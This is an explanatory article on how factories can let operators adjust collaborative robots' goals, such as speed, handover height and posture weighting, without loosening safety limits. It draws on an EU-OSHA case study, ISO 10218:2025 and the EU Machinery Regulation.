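# Operator control over the goals of collaborative robots in safety-critical workstations

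## Collaborative robots and what their operators can change

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is designed or installed to work in a space it shares with people. The typical cobot is a jointed arm, mounted on a bench or stand, that carries parts, drives screws, feeds machines or welds. A conventional industrial robot does the same jobs behind a fence that keeps people out of reach while the arm moves at full speed. A cobot usually has no fence, so its designers limit how hard it can push, or add sensors that stop it when someone touches it or comes too close. These safeguards reduce its performance. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, notes that cobots exert less force, carry lighter loads, reach less far and move more slowly than traditional robots, though they are cheaper and easier to install and move.

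In return, the factory gets access to the machine. In *Working with Bounded Collaboration* (Cheon, Schneiders and Skov, 2022), a project engineer at a Danish actuator maker says an operator can clear a fault at a cobot in 20 seconds, compared with two minutes when someone has to open a safety zone, walk in and restart the cell. But a cobot does not by itself make a workstation safe to share. Callari, Curzi and Lohse (2025) point out in *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing?* that even an arm with every built-in safety feature becomes dangerous when someone fits a sharp tool to it, and the whole installation then needs a new risk assessment.

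Cobots are a growing minority of industrial robots. Factories installed about 11,000 in 2017 (2.8% of new industrial robots) and more than 64,500 in 2024 (nearly 12%), according to Plastech's trade-press report *Automotive leads new installs*. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which EU-OSHA cites, 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace.

Several parties shape a cobot workstation before production begins. The manufacturer builds the arm. The integrator chooses the gripper, programs the movements and validates the workstation against the safety standards. The employer decides to install it and is responsible for the risk assessment and training. The operator works with the cobot during production and mostly inherits the others' decisions. Some of those decisions concern the robot's goals, such as how fast to work, how much to reduce strain on the operator's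 shoulders, and who gets the dull or heavy jobs. Operators experience the results every shift and may well know things about them that the integrator did not. The design problem is to let operators act on that knowledge without weakening any protection against injury.

### A cobot that lifts parts

EU-OSHA's 2023 case study *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier (ID1)* describes a workstation on a production line at a company that employs around 1,700 people in Slovenia. A six-axis arm, rated for loads of up to 15 kg, picks up a part at a height of 100 cm and holds it still while a worker inspects it. If the part passes, the worker directs the cobot to place it on a storage pallet. The arm follows hard-coded movements and uses no artificial intelligence. One standard program covers about 80% of the line's production, and engineers adjust the routine for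 the rest. The company's automation department chose the arm and the company programmed it, so the employer did much of the integrator's work.

The parts weigh between 2.5 and 3.5 kg, and the cobot makes an estimated 600 to 700 lifts a day. The daily load therefore lies between

600 × 2.5 kg = 1,500 kg and 700 × 3.5 kg = 2,450 kg.

That is one and a half to almost two and a half tonnes that workers used to lift by hand. If the day is a single eight-hour shift (an illustrative assumption), a part arrives every 41 to 48 seconds. The strain comes from repetition, since few people would worry about lifting 3 kg once. The tonnage probably understates how much physical work the cobot saves, because it counts each part once, and a worker without the cobot also has to hold and turn the part during the inspection.

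The company automated the lift for several reasons. The cobot was the first on the production line, and the production manager said of the project, "The goal was to learn." Management also wanted more output. The workforce was ageing, and less lifting would let older workers stay in the job longer and might spare younger ones a strain injury later. People whose health rules out repeated lifting can now work at the station as well.

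At first, workers feared for their jobs, and some were afraid of the cobot itself. Interviewees reported that these fears faded, more through using the cobot than through training, and that operators now find it helpful, notice the physical benefit and feel no pressure to perform. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it rests on at most five interviews, the company gathered its feedback informally, and use of the cobot was compulsory. It was also too early to tell whether strain injuries had fallen. The automation engineers, who had little motive to criticize the project, complained that the worker now does more disjointed tasks and switches between them more often, so the overall workload may have gone up.

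At full speed, the arm exceeded the limits on speed and force, so the engineers slowed it down. The permitted force depends on which part of the body the arm might hit. Shorter workers are at more risk because of where it might hit them, so the engineers chose one speed low enough to protect them too. They would not go below a certain speed, however, because the line had to keep up its output.

### Limits, goals and two kinds of override

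The force limit and the output target both acted on the same number, but the force limit is a constraint, which the robot must respect whatever its objectives are. Output is an objective, a quantity that the robot's planner (the software that chooses its movements) tries to improve. Other objectives include cycle time, a posture score and the evenness of the workload. The Slovenian cobot has no such planner because its engineers planned its movements in advance. The company turned its output target into a minimum speed, which made the target look like a second constraint. But nobody is injured when a pallet fills five minutes late, and management could relax the target at any time. An operator can therefore reasonably ask to reconsider the output target, but not the force limit.

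A small calculation shows how the two work inside a planner. Every number in it is illustrative. Suppose the planner has to choose where to hold the part for inspection, and gives each option a cost

J = (w₁ × extra seconds) + (w₂ × posture score),

where a higher posture score means a worse posture, w₁ and w₂ are the weights on time and posture, and the lowest cost wins. A high handover takes no extra time and scores 5 for posture. A low handover takes 3 extra seconds and scores 3. With both weights at 1, the high handover costs 5 and the low one 6, so the planner picks the high one. Raise the posture weight to 2 and the costs become 10 and 9, and the part arrives low.

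The switch happens at a posture weight of 1.5. An operator who raises the weight from 1 to 1.4 will see no change and might reasonably think the control is broken.

Another route to the handover might take no extra time and score 2 for posture, but swing the part past the operator's face. This route would have the lowest cost at any positive weights. If it breaks a safety limit, however, the planner must discard it before comparing costs, so no setting of the weights can make the planner choose it.

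Changing a weight is the most far-reaching step an operator might take at such a workstation. The table lists levels of operator control, starting with the most immediate, and compares them with what operators could do at the Slovenian station.

| Step | What it would mean at the lifting workstation | Open to operators there? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt the arm in mid-lift | Yes |
| Slow down | Have the arm approach more gently | No, engineers fix the speed |
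| Move the handover point | Have the part arrive at elbow height, say | No, but they can change the height of their desk |
| Reassign a task | Place some of the parts by hand | No, the cobot does the lifting and its use is compulsory |
| Change the weight of a goal | Make posture count for more and cycle time for less | No, the program contains no weights |

Stopping or slowing the robot is an action override, which changes what the robot is doing now. Giving posture a new weight is an objective override, which changes what the robot will aim for from now on. Moving the handover point or reassigning a task can be either. For example, lowering the part currently in the gripper is an action override, but if the robot stores the lower height as its target for every later part, the operator has changed an objective, though a narrow one.

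The difference matters because the work is repetitive. An operator who stops the arm when a part arrives too high gets relief from one lift, but the next part arrives at the same height less than a minute later, as do the several hundred after it. With only a stop button, the operator must either put up with the posture or hold up the line. However, a needless stop delays the line by a few seconds, while a badly chosen weight in the robot's objective affects every later lift and perhaps the colleague on the next shift, so an objective override needs more checking than a stop.

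The Slovenian company gave operators little control over the cobot for safety reasons. The cobot's path avoids the places where the worker moves, so changing its movements could create a collision risk, and only experts may edit the code. This restriction is justified for the movements. But in a hard-coded robot, the program that sets the safe path also contains the engineers' judgment of how to trade speed against comfort, so operators can't change that either. Operators asked for more say over the machine and wanted to learn to deal with its errors themselves. The company set up a course, and some of them qualified as Production Line Adjusters, who check the cobot and clear malfunctions. They gained a skill and some independence from the engineers, but no influence over the robot's goals.

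### How much collaboration there is

The Slovenian station is not unusually restrictive. In *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone et al., 2020), nine manufacturing experts described how companies use cobots. Most applications involved only low-level interaction, such as pressing start and stop buttons, and companies seldom moved a cobot from job to job. The experts also thought that more ambitious uses would require traditional robotics skills, although cobots are marketed as programmable by anyone.

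Nine interviews are not many, but larger studies since then have had similar results. Cheon and colleagues analysed 115 customer stories published by two cobot makers, interviewed 14 people and visited two Danish companies. Many of the stories praised the cobot for freeing workers to do something else, although one would expect marketing material to emphasise collaboration. The project engineer with the 20-second repairs said that in most of the setups he knew of, the robot stood alone and handled parts, a job an ordinary industrial robot could have done. Only two of the 14 interviewees were production workers, so the study is better evidence of how firms arrange the work than of how operators experience it.

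One of those two was a welder whom the researchers call Margot. Before the cobot came, she clamped metal profiles to a round table, welded them and turned the table by hand between welds. Now she clamps the profiles, steps behind a curtain about three metres away, checks the settings on a tablet, presses start and waits about a minute while the robot welds. Cheon and colleagues describe this as a change of job identity, from welder to supporter of a robot.

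Her case also shows that closer collaboration with a robot does not by itself give operators a say in its goals. Margot and her robot never work on the piece at the same moment, yet adjusting the robot's parameters is part of her job. The Slovenian operator and cobot work on the same part at the same time, which is closer collaboration than in most installations, but that operator can adjust only the desk.

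In the most recent of these field studies, Callari and colleagues carried out 39 interviews between March and December 2024 and spent two hours in a car plant. They call human-robot collaboration in manufacturing "still a vision". They found workers and cobots doing unrelated jobs in separate places, taking turns in a fixed sequence, or working at the same time on separate tasks within one process. Firms tend to begin by giving the robot a task that a person already does, because a known task is easy to specify and moving it disrupts little else. Many of the firms' business cases ended in a decision not to install a cobot. The Slovenian company is planning mainly fully automated cells for its next projects because these are currently easier and cheaper to set up. The interviewees were mostly engineers, managers and academics, with one trade union official, so the operators' view is largely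 missing here too.

*Boundary Crossings* (Pietrykowski and Folster, 2019) compared three car-industry firms and found that cobots could displace, enhance or expand workers' agency, meaning their scope to act on their own judgement, depending partly on how the workplace was structured. However, EU-OSHA reports broader survey data in which cobots are associated with more intense work, less autonomy and more surveillance. This correlation may partly reflect the kind of factory that buys cobots.

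### Learned controllers

The robots discussed so far mostly repeat what an engineer wrote, but that is changing. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. The federation expects artificial intelligence, machine vision and easier programming to open up further applications. In its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), it also concedes that AI-based autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex and more necessary. This concession deserves some weight because the federation is the industry's trade body and exists to promote robots.

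A learned controller gets its behaviour from data, such as recorded demonstrations or trial and error against a score. Its movements can vary with the situation, and no single line of code determines how it trades speed against comfort. The Slovenian company announces changes in the robot's tasks at least one shift ahead, but does not tell operators about software changes because it says these do not affect them. That policy is defensible for a hard-coded arm with fixed movements, but an update to a learned controller could change how high the part arrives, how fast it arrives, and what the robot does when the operator is late, even if the task stays the same.

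Learning also lets operators shape a robot's behaviour in a way that hard-coded arms never allowed. *Empowering Social Sustainability Through Human centered HRC* (Lario, Fraile and colleagues, 2024) describes pilot projects in AI-PRISM, a European research programme. In one, at a furniture factory, operators are to teach painting robots by demonstration and concentrate on quality inspection themselves. The pilots' figures, such as 30% less physical discomfort at a brewery, are targets, not results. Demonstration is also an indirect way to set a goal, because the recorded movement is the same whether an operator guides the arm lower to spare a sore shoulder or to get better light on the part.

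## Setting the safety limits that operators cannot loosen

Before operators get a say in the robot's goals, the integrator has to sort the quantities at the workstation into constraints, which operators cannot loosen, and objectives, which they can influence. A workable test is whether exceeding the value once could injure someone. Contact force is a constraint because too much of it could cause injury, while the order in which parts arrive is an objective because an awkward order only annoys the operator.

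Many quantities are partly safety constraints and partly objectives. Speed has a limit that protects the operator, and below that limit it is a matter of output and comfort. If the handover height is too high, the arm may pass the operator's face, and if it is too low, the gripper may pin a thigh against the bench. The integrator fixes the upper and lower limits as constraints and leaves the heights between them open. Posture is harder to classify because poor posture can cause strain injuries, but no single lift causes one. It therefore makes more sense to treat posture as an objective, perhaps with a cap.

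Engineers have a motive to classify every limit as a constraint, since nobody is blamed for a limit that was too strict. One remedy is to require the integrator to record the injury each constraint prevents, including the body part, what it would be crushed against or struck by, and when in the robot's cycle the injury would occur. Any limit without such an entry is reclassified as an objective.

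These limits come from the risk assessment, which covers only one installation. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers three set-ups for fastening the same aircraft collars: fixed sensors, a robot with a moving safety zone, and a non-collaborative arrangement. The hazards differ between set-ups even though the job is the same, so an integrator can't copy a speed limit from one station to the next.

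### What the 2025 standards changed

Engineers take most of their rules from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the arm as the manufacturer supplies it, which the standard treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished installation and applies mainly to the integrator. The detailed rules for sharing a workspace were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), until the 2025 editions incorporated it, mostly into Part 2.

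Both parts avoid the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An application includes the arm, its gripper, the workpieces and the task program. An operator who edits the program or switches to a heavier part therefore changes what the integrator validated, even if the arm stays the same.

The new Part 1 is also much more explicit about safety functions, the validated control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their controls usually need only performance level b on a reliability scale from a to e. Most industrial robots are Class II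 and must meet the usual, stricter requirements. Both parts now cover cybersecurity, because an intruder with access to the controller might be able to raise a speed limit.

The rules on distance are firmer than the rules on contact. In Part 2, the annex on separation distance is normative (required), while the annex on contact limits is informative (guidance). ISO had already warned in the 2016 specification that it expected the force values to change in later editions.

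Factories will work under a mix of old and new rules for some time. Part 1 does not apply to robots built before its publication, and European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The Slovenian cobot predates the new editions. EU-OSHA reports that outdated national regulations and a lack of good examples made it harder for the company to balance efficiency and safety.

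### Four safeguards

EU-OSHA describes four methods for protecting people who share a space with a robot. An integrator can use one or combine several.

- **Monitored standstill.** The arm stops when someone enters the shared space. Its power stays on, and the control system checks that it remains still.
- **Hand-guided control.** The operator moves the arm with a joystick or similar device, within limits on speed and position. Letting go stops it.
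- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track the person, and the arm slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance.
- **Power and force limiting.** The arm may touch the person, but only with a force and pressure below set limits.

For the last method, it matters whether the body part that is hit can move away. The 2016 specification calls contact transient if the body part can recoil, and quasi-static if the arm clamps it against something else. An arm that gives a harmless knock in open space may therefore be dangerous next to a steel post.

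The lifting station probably needs more than one method. The engineers slowed the arm to meet force limits, as in power and force limiting, but holding a part still for inspection is closer to a monitored standstill.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that engineers typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at the workstation. The Slovenian company did the same. The arm therefore moves slowly even when nobody is near it. Separation monitoring lets the arm speed up when people are far away, provided that someone can work out what distance is safe.

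### How much distance a moving arm needs

Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that the method depends on external sensors observing the space around the robot. The system compares the measured distance with a minimum, the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

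Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The table shows the calculation for an arm at two speeds, and all the values are illustrative. The person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, and the system takes 0.1 s to react. At 1.0 m/s the arm needs 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop, and at 0.5 m/s it needs 0.15 s and 0.0375 m.

| Term | Meaning | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | Distance the person walks while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.40 m |
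| Sᵣ | Distance the arm travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Sₛ | Distance the arm travels while braking | 0.15 m | 0.0375 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it (C), for error in the person's measured position (Z_d) and for error in the robot's position (Z_r) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Sₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | about 0.69 m |

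Halving the arm's speed lets the operator stand 40 cm closer. Of that, 24 cm comes from the shorter distance a person can walk toward the arm before it stops, because a slower arm stops sooner.

With these values, however, even an arm that barely moves must stay 0.36 m from the person, which is the 0.16 m that the person walks during the reaction time plus 0.20 m of allowances. An operator therefore can't take a part from a moving arm under separation monitoring alone. For a handover, the arm must either stop or limit its force.

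The slower speed adds little time. Ignoring acceleration, a movement of 0.8 m takes 0.8 s at full speed and 1.6 s at half speed, so one such movement in each of 650 lifts adds 520 seconds, or just under nine minutes a day. Slowing down could even save time if the operator tends to stand 0.9 m away, because the faster arm has to stop and wait at that distance while the slower one keeps moving. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* recommends keeping the separation distance as short as possible for a similar reason, since an excessive distance makes the robot brake unnecessarily.

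The required distance also depends on things few people think of as safety settings, such as the gripper's weight. If a heavier gripper increases the robot's full-speed stopping time to 0.4 s and its stopping distance to 0.2 m, the required distance rises to 1.30 m, and a station still set to 1.09 m is 21 cm short.

That is why someone has to measure the result, and COVR, a European project on cobot safety, publishes test protocols for doing so. In COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), the tester brings the robot to a full stop and measures the remaining distance. *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, also from COVR, calls for a high-speed camera and warns that the risk assessment must come first. The test can only confirm a safeguard against a hazard that somebody has already identified.

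### Why a stop button cannot be the main safeguard

The 0.1 s reaction time in the example is for a sensor and a controller. A person with a stop button reacts much more slowly, and researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) were studying the consequences in the 1980s. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1982) concerns overrun distance, the distance the arm travels after an unexpected movement begins. If the overrun is long enough, the arm can crush a technician against a fixed object before anyone stops it.

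*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* (1988) measured how far a robot went before a person pressed a button in response to an unexpected movement, and how often the person failed to respond. Nine male volunteers aged 20 to 30, none of whom worked in robot programming or maintenance, watched a General Electric P-50 robot that sometimes continued past the point where they expected it to stop.

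In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987), Helander, Karwan and Etherton divide a person's reaction into noticing the movement, deciding that it is dangerous, and reaching the button. Reaching the button takes longer when it is small or far away. In their pilot experiment, also with nine men, the distance the robot covered before it stopped rose linearly with its speed, as one would expect if people take roughly the same time to react whatever the speed.

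If a person takes one second to press the stop button, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels 1 m before it starts braking and another 0.15 m while braking, for a total of 1.15 m. An automatic system that reacts in 0.1 s stops the same arm in 0.25 m. Slowing the arm to 0.5 m/s reduces the manual stopping distance to about 0.54 m, which is still enough to trap someone against a bench.

The evidence is old, the samples are tiny, and Helander and his co-authors found it hard to interpret what their results meant for safety. But the volunteers probably performed better than operators would at work. They were young and had nothing else to do, whereas an operator at the lifting station is looking at the part and has already done so hundreds of times that day. Slowing the arm also doesn't help an operator who never notices it moving.

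The stop button is still necessary because it covers hazards that the sensors miss. The assessed risk should be acceptable even if nobody presses the button in time.

### The one-way rule

Operators may tighten a safety limit immediately and without approval, but loosening one requires a new risk assessment and a new validation. The rule for loosening is stricter because a mistake can lead to someone losing a hand, whereas tightening a limit by mistake wastes time.

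This is a design rule and goes a little beyond the wording of the standards, but it fits them well. Guertler, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Principles to support safe design of collabortive robotic systems*, summarise what ISO/TS 15066 required of robots that rely on built-in limits. The limits must stay active at all times and be strict enough to reduce the risk sufficiently, and the settings must have protection against unauthorised and accidental changes. An operator who could slow the arm by editing those settings could also speed it up. The operator's setting therefore needs a separate place in the software, and the stricter of the two values applies:

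speed limit in force = min(validated limit, operator's limit).

The robot's speed limit is the lower of the validated limit and the operator's setting. If the validated limit is 1.0 m/s, an operator who enters 0.5 gets 0.5, and one who enters 1.5 gets 1.0. For a separation distance, the larger value applies. Cancelling a speed reduction restores the validated value and needs no new assessment. A key or password protects the validated values. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes similar protection for the robot's operating modes, with a selector that locks in each position or access codes that restrict certain functions.

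The rule depends on what counts as "tighter", which is not always obvious. Suppose an operator halves the arm's speed and the system shortens the separation distance from 1.09 m to 0.69 m. If a colleague later cancels the speed reduction but the distance stays at 0.69 m, the arm runs at full speed with 40 cm too little room. The safety system must therefore set the distance from the speed it measures, not the speed someone has entered.

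Other settings are harder to limit because a change that reduces one risk can increase another. A weaker grip applies less force, but the gripper may drop the part. Harder braking shortens the stopping distance, but the jolt can throw the part out of the gripper. Moving the handover point lower protects the face but exposes the thighs, so the change is neither tighter nor looser.

The integrator has to check every control before giving it to operators. Moving a control in the permitted direction must not raise the risk in any phase of the cycle. Reducing speed along a fixed path will usually pass this check. Changing grip force or braking rate usually won't, so those settings should stay with the integrator. Stopping is an exception, because operators must always be able to stop the arm even though some stops are dangerous.

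### Stops, restarts and exit states

A person triggers an emergency stop, typically by hitting a red button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when someone steps inside the separation distance. A normal stop is the ordinary way to end the work.

The rules for restarting depend on why the arm stopped. After a monitored standstill, or a stop because someone came too close, the arm may resume by itself once the person has moved away. Guertler and colleagues explain that after the system detects a failure in one of its safety-related parts, the arm must wait for an operator outside the shared space to restart it deliberately. This keeps the operator out of the arm's path, but the operator still has to check that no one else is in it. Releasing an emergency stop should never set the arm moving, which should take a separate command.

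Stopping a robot can do harm when it has already pinned someone. Etherton and Collins (1990), in *Working with robots*, describe NIOSH's investigation of two deaths in the United States. In one, a hydraulic robot pinned the operator of a die-casting system between its rear end and a steel safety pole. A robot that stops and holds its position in such a case keeps pressing on the person. The best protection is a layout without gaps where someone can be pinned. Where gaps remain, the robot can back off automatically after a contact, and both parts of ISO 10218 cover moving the arm without drive power. The operator should be able to move it with one hand, because the other may be in the gripper.

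Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, gives a useful name to what is missing from a plain stop button. A robot that loses its permission to act in the middle of a movement needs an approved exit state, a condition in which it can safely come to rest. For the lifting station, the list might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| When the stop comes | What could go wrong | Exit state |
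|---|---|---|
| The empty arm is travelling | It stops in someone's way | Halt on the path and hold position |
| The gripper is closing on a part | It catches a finger | Halt, then open the gripper |
| The arm is carrying a part | The part falls on a foot | Halt and keep gripping, even if the power fails |
| The part is touching down on the pallet | It catches a hand underneath | Halt, then lift slightly without letting go |

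No single default for the gripper works throughout the cycle. Opening it at the start of the lift frees a trapped finger, but opening it a few seconds later would drop a part weighing up to 3.5 kg from about a metre. The controller therefore has to track the phase of the cycle, and this tracking becomes part of the safety system.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing exit states by withdrawing permission at random moments, comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. This practitioner's proposal, published in a trade magazine, is not backed by a trial, but it would avoid the mistake of testing a stop button only when the arm is empty.

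### Putting a certified layer around a learned controller

A list of phases is easy to write for a hard-coded arm, but a learned controller may produce movements that nobody has seen before, and no integrator can test them all. The extreme case is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces robot commands. In their survey of these models, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) stress that errors have physical and possibly irreversible effects, so filtering the output afterwards is no help, and that a slow check may come too late. They list certified robustness, a proof that the model will behave acceptably under disturbance, as an open problem.

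If nobody can certify the model, the integrator can still certify a simpler safety layer between the model and the motors. The model proposes a movement, and the safety layer allows it, slows it down or replaces it with a stop. Operators' preferences act on the model or planner, before the safety layer, so they can't loosen its limits.

Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, built a layer of this kind for separation monitoring. It works in short steps:

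1. While the robot carries out one small piece of its movement, the layer takes the next piece and adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
2. The layer calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during that plan, and all the space that a person nearby could reach in the same time.
3. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot may go ahead with the next piece.
4. If they do overlap, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre from the previous step, which the layer has already checked.

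The robot therefore never moves without a verified way to stop. It also brakes if the layer detects a sensor fault or cannot confirm that it has located everyone nearby. Braking changes only the arm's speed along the planned path, so the arm never swerves off it.

The researchers compared this with a fixed zone that stops the robot whenever someone enters, in trials on three separate days. Their layer reduced stoppage time by 36%, and participants came to understand the robot's movements better over the trials. However, the researchers tracked people with a motion-capture system, which factories rarely have. The guarantee also holds only if the sensors locate everyone correctly and the arm brakes as calculated. A heavier gripper could invalidate the guarantee, just as it invalidates the separation formula.

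The layer runs alongside an existing planner, which could in principle be a learned one. Some vision-language-action models output a short sequence of future actions at a time, which suits this design because the layer needs a stretch of path to check and brake along. But the layer checks only what its designers specified. If it monitors position and speed, it will not stop the model from putting a faulty part on the pallet, offering the operator the sharp edge of a part, or opening the gripper too early. The integrator can add a rule for the gripper. Handing over the sharp edge is harder to express as a limit, and it may be safer to keep a learned controller away from parts with sharp edges.

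The safety layer itself can also include learned components. The framework in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* uses neural networks to locate people, so that the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. If the network missed someone nearby, it would allow the robot to move at full speed close to them. Under the one-way rule, the learned detector may slow the arm below the speed that a certified scanner allows, but never raise it above that limit. This gives up most of the network's intended benefit, which the factory can recover only by validating the detector as a safety function in its own right.

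## Deciding who may change which goals, and what the law requires

Within the safety limits, someone still has to decide how fast the arm works, where it offers the part and how much the operator's comfort counts. If the factory never writes down who decides, it will usually be whoever has the password, which at the Slovenian lifting station means the engineers.

A table of decision rights records, for every goal, who may change it, within what range and for how long, who hears about the change, and who can reverse it. A good way to decide who may change a goal is to ask whom the change affects. The handover height affects only the person inspecting the part, so that person should set it, but no single operator should set the output target, because it affects the whole line.

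The table below supposes that the company had given the lifting station a planner that weighs time against posture. All its numbers are illustrative.

| Goal or setting | Who may change it | Range | How long it lasts | Who hears about it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm speed below the safety limit | Operator at the station | Any speed up to the validated 1.0 m/s | Until that operator leaves the station | Supervisor | That operator |
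| Handover height | Operator at the station | 95 to 115 cm | Returns whenever that operator logs in | Nobody | That operator |
| Weight on posture (the weight on time stays at 1) | Operator at the station | 1 to 2 | Until the end of the shift | Supervisor and next shift | That operator, or the supervisor with a written reason |
| Parts that people place by hand | Operators on the line, together with the supervisor | 0 to 10% | One week | Everyone on the line | Any operator who has to do the extra lifting |
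| Output target | Production manager | 600 to 700 parts a day | Until the next monthly review | Operators, before the shift starts | Production manager |
| Safety limits | Integrator, after a new risk assessment | Whatever the assessment supports | Until the next validation | Operators and supervisor | Integrator; operators may always tighten them |

An operator's temporary speed reduction should expire only while the arm is standing still, and the next operator should confirm the new speed before the arm moves. If the reduction expired in the middle of a lift, the arm would speed up next to the person who had slowed it down.

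The people listed in the "who hears about it" column need a reliable way to learn of changes. EU-OSHA describes an online platform at the Slovenian company for reporting accidents and near misses. It forwards each report to the supervisor, who brings in the safety engineer if necessary. Other feedback is passed on in conversation, which is fine for requesting training but unreliable for telling the night shift that somebody has changed a weight. The company also faced a language barrier among its operators, so a table like this one should hang at the station in the languages they read.

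### When people disagree

Suppose the operator raises the posture weight to 2. In the earlier example, this makes the part arrive lower and adds 3 seconds to each handover. At 650 parts in an eight-hour shift, each part takes about 44.3 seconds. With the extra 3 seconds it takes 47.3, and the station finishes about 609 parts, 41 fewer than before. (If the arm normally waits for the inspection to finish, some of the 3 seconds may cost nothing.)

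The supervisor sees the shortfall and wants the old setting back. According to the table, the supervisor can cancel the posture weight but has to give a reason, which the operator can dispute. The supervisor cannot cancel a speed reduction, because that would make the arm move faster beside someone who wanted it slower. If the line needs the output, the supervisor can talk to the operator or discuss the target with the production manager.

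The operator and the supervisor aren't equals in this dispute, since the supervisor probably writes the operator's appraisal. An operator who knows that every change appears on a screen under their name may stop making changes. The supervisor needs to know the current setting but rarely needs a history of who chose it.

Conflicts between shifts are easier to prevent. If a tall operator on the early shift prefers the part at 115 cm and a short one on the late shift prefers it at 95 cm, an average of 105 cm suits neither. Settings that depend on a person's body should therefore change with the operator. Shared settings should return to a default at the end of the shift, and the shifts should agree on that default, because many people will never change it.

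The hardest conflict is between one worker's comfort and another's load. If management still insists on 650 parts a day, somebody may have to place the missing 41 by hand. At 3 kg each, they would lift 123 kg a day that the cobot would otherwise have lifted. The change may still be worth making, since the first operator gets a better posture for 609 parts, but a change that moves work to a colleague needs that colleague's agreement. If they can't agree, the supervisor can order a trial week and then decide, because a permanent veto would favour whoever is already comfortable.

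### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It is aimed at new machines, so the Slovenian cobot should not have to meet it unless the company substantially modifies the workstation.

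A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes significant new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements. The decision-rights table is legally useful because a manufacturer that includes the operators' ranges in the original risk assessment has planned for changes within them. That assessment does not cover a new control that an engineer adds two years later.

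A factory may itself be the manufacturer, because the European Union treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A company that bought an arm and programmed its own workstation in 2027, as the Slovenian company did earlier, would probably have the manufacturer's duties as well as the employer's.

The regulation is close to the one-way rule on operators' control. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and the control system must prevent any change of settings that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether made by an operator or by the machine's own learning. The manufacturer may allow harmless changes but does not have to. The regulation also settles one dispute between operator and supervisor. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stops. A supervisor with a control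 screen in the office could therefore stop the arm at any time, but could not change its speed while the operator was controlling it from the station.

The regulation has extra requirements for "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that the machine develops after installation, for instance by learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve. Machine-learning systems that perform safety functions also face a stricter conformity assessment. A learned system that detects people near the arm would fall into this group. A planner that learns where an operator prefers to have the part probably would not, if a separate certified layer keeps its movements safe.

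Control systems must keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must keep data on their safety decisions for one year. These records serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies. A supervisor can't use this requirement to justify collecting data to compare how often each operator overrides the robot.

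Protection against moving parts must take account of the psychological stress that interaction with the machine may cause, whether people and machines work together or only share a space. Under the general ergonomics requirement, designers must also reduce discomfort, fatigue, and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible, allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, and avoid strenuous postures and a work rate set by the machine. A self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why.

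A cobot that presented a part every 44 seconds whether or not the operator was ready would fit these principles poorly. The Slovenian arm waits for the worker's signal before it puts a part away, and EU-OSHA reports that the worker now has more time for inspection. An adjustable posture weight would allow for differences between operators, but an adjustable desk might also satisfy the regulation.

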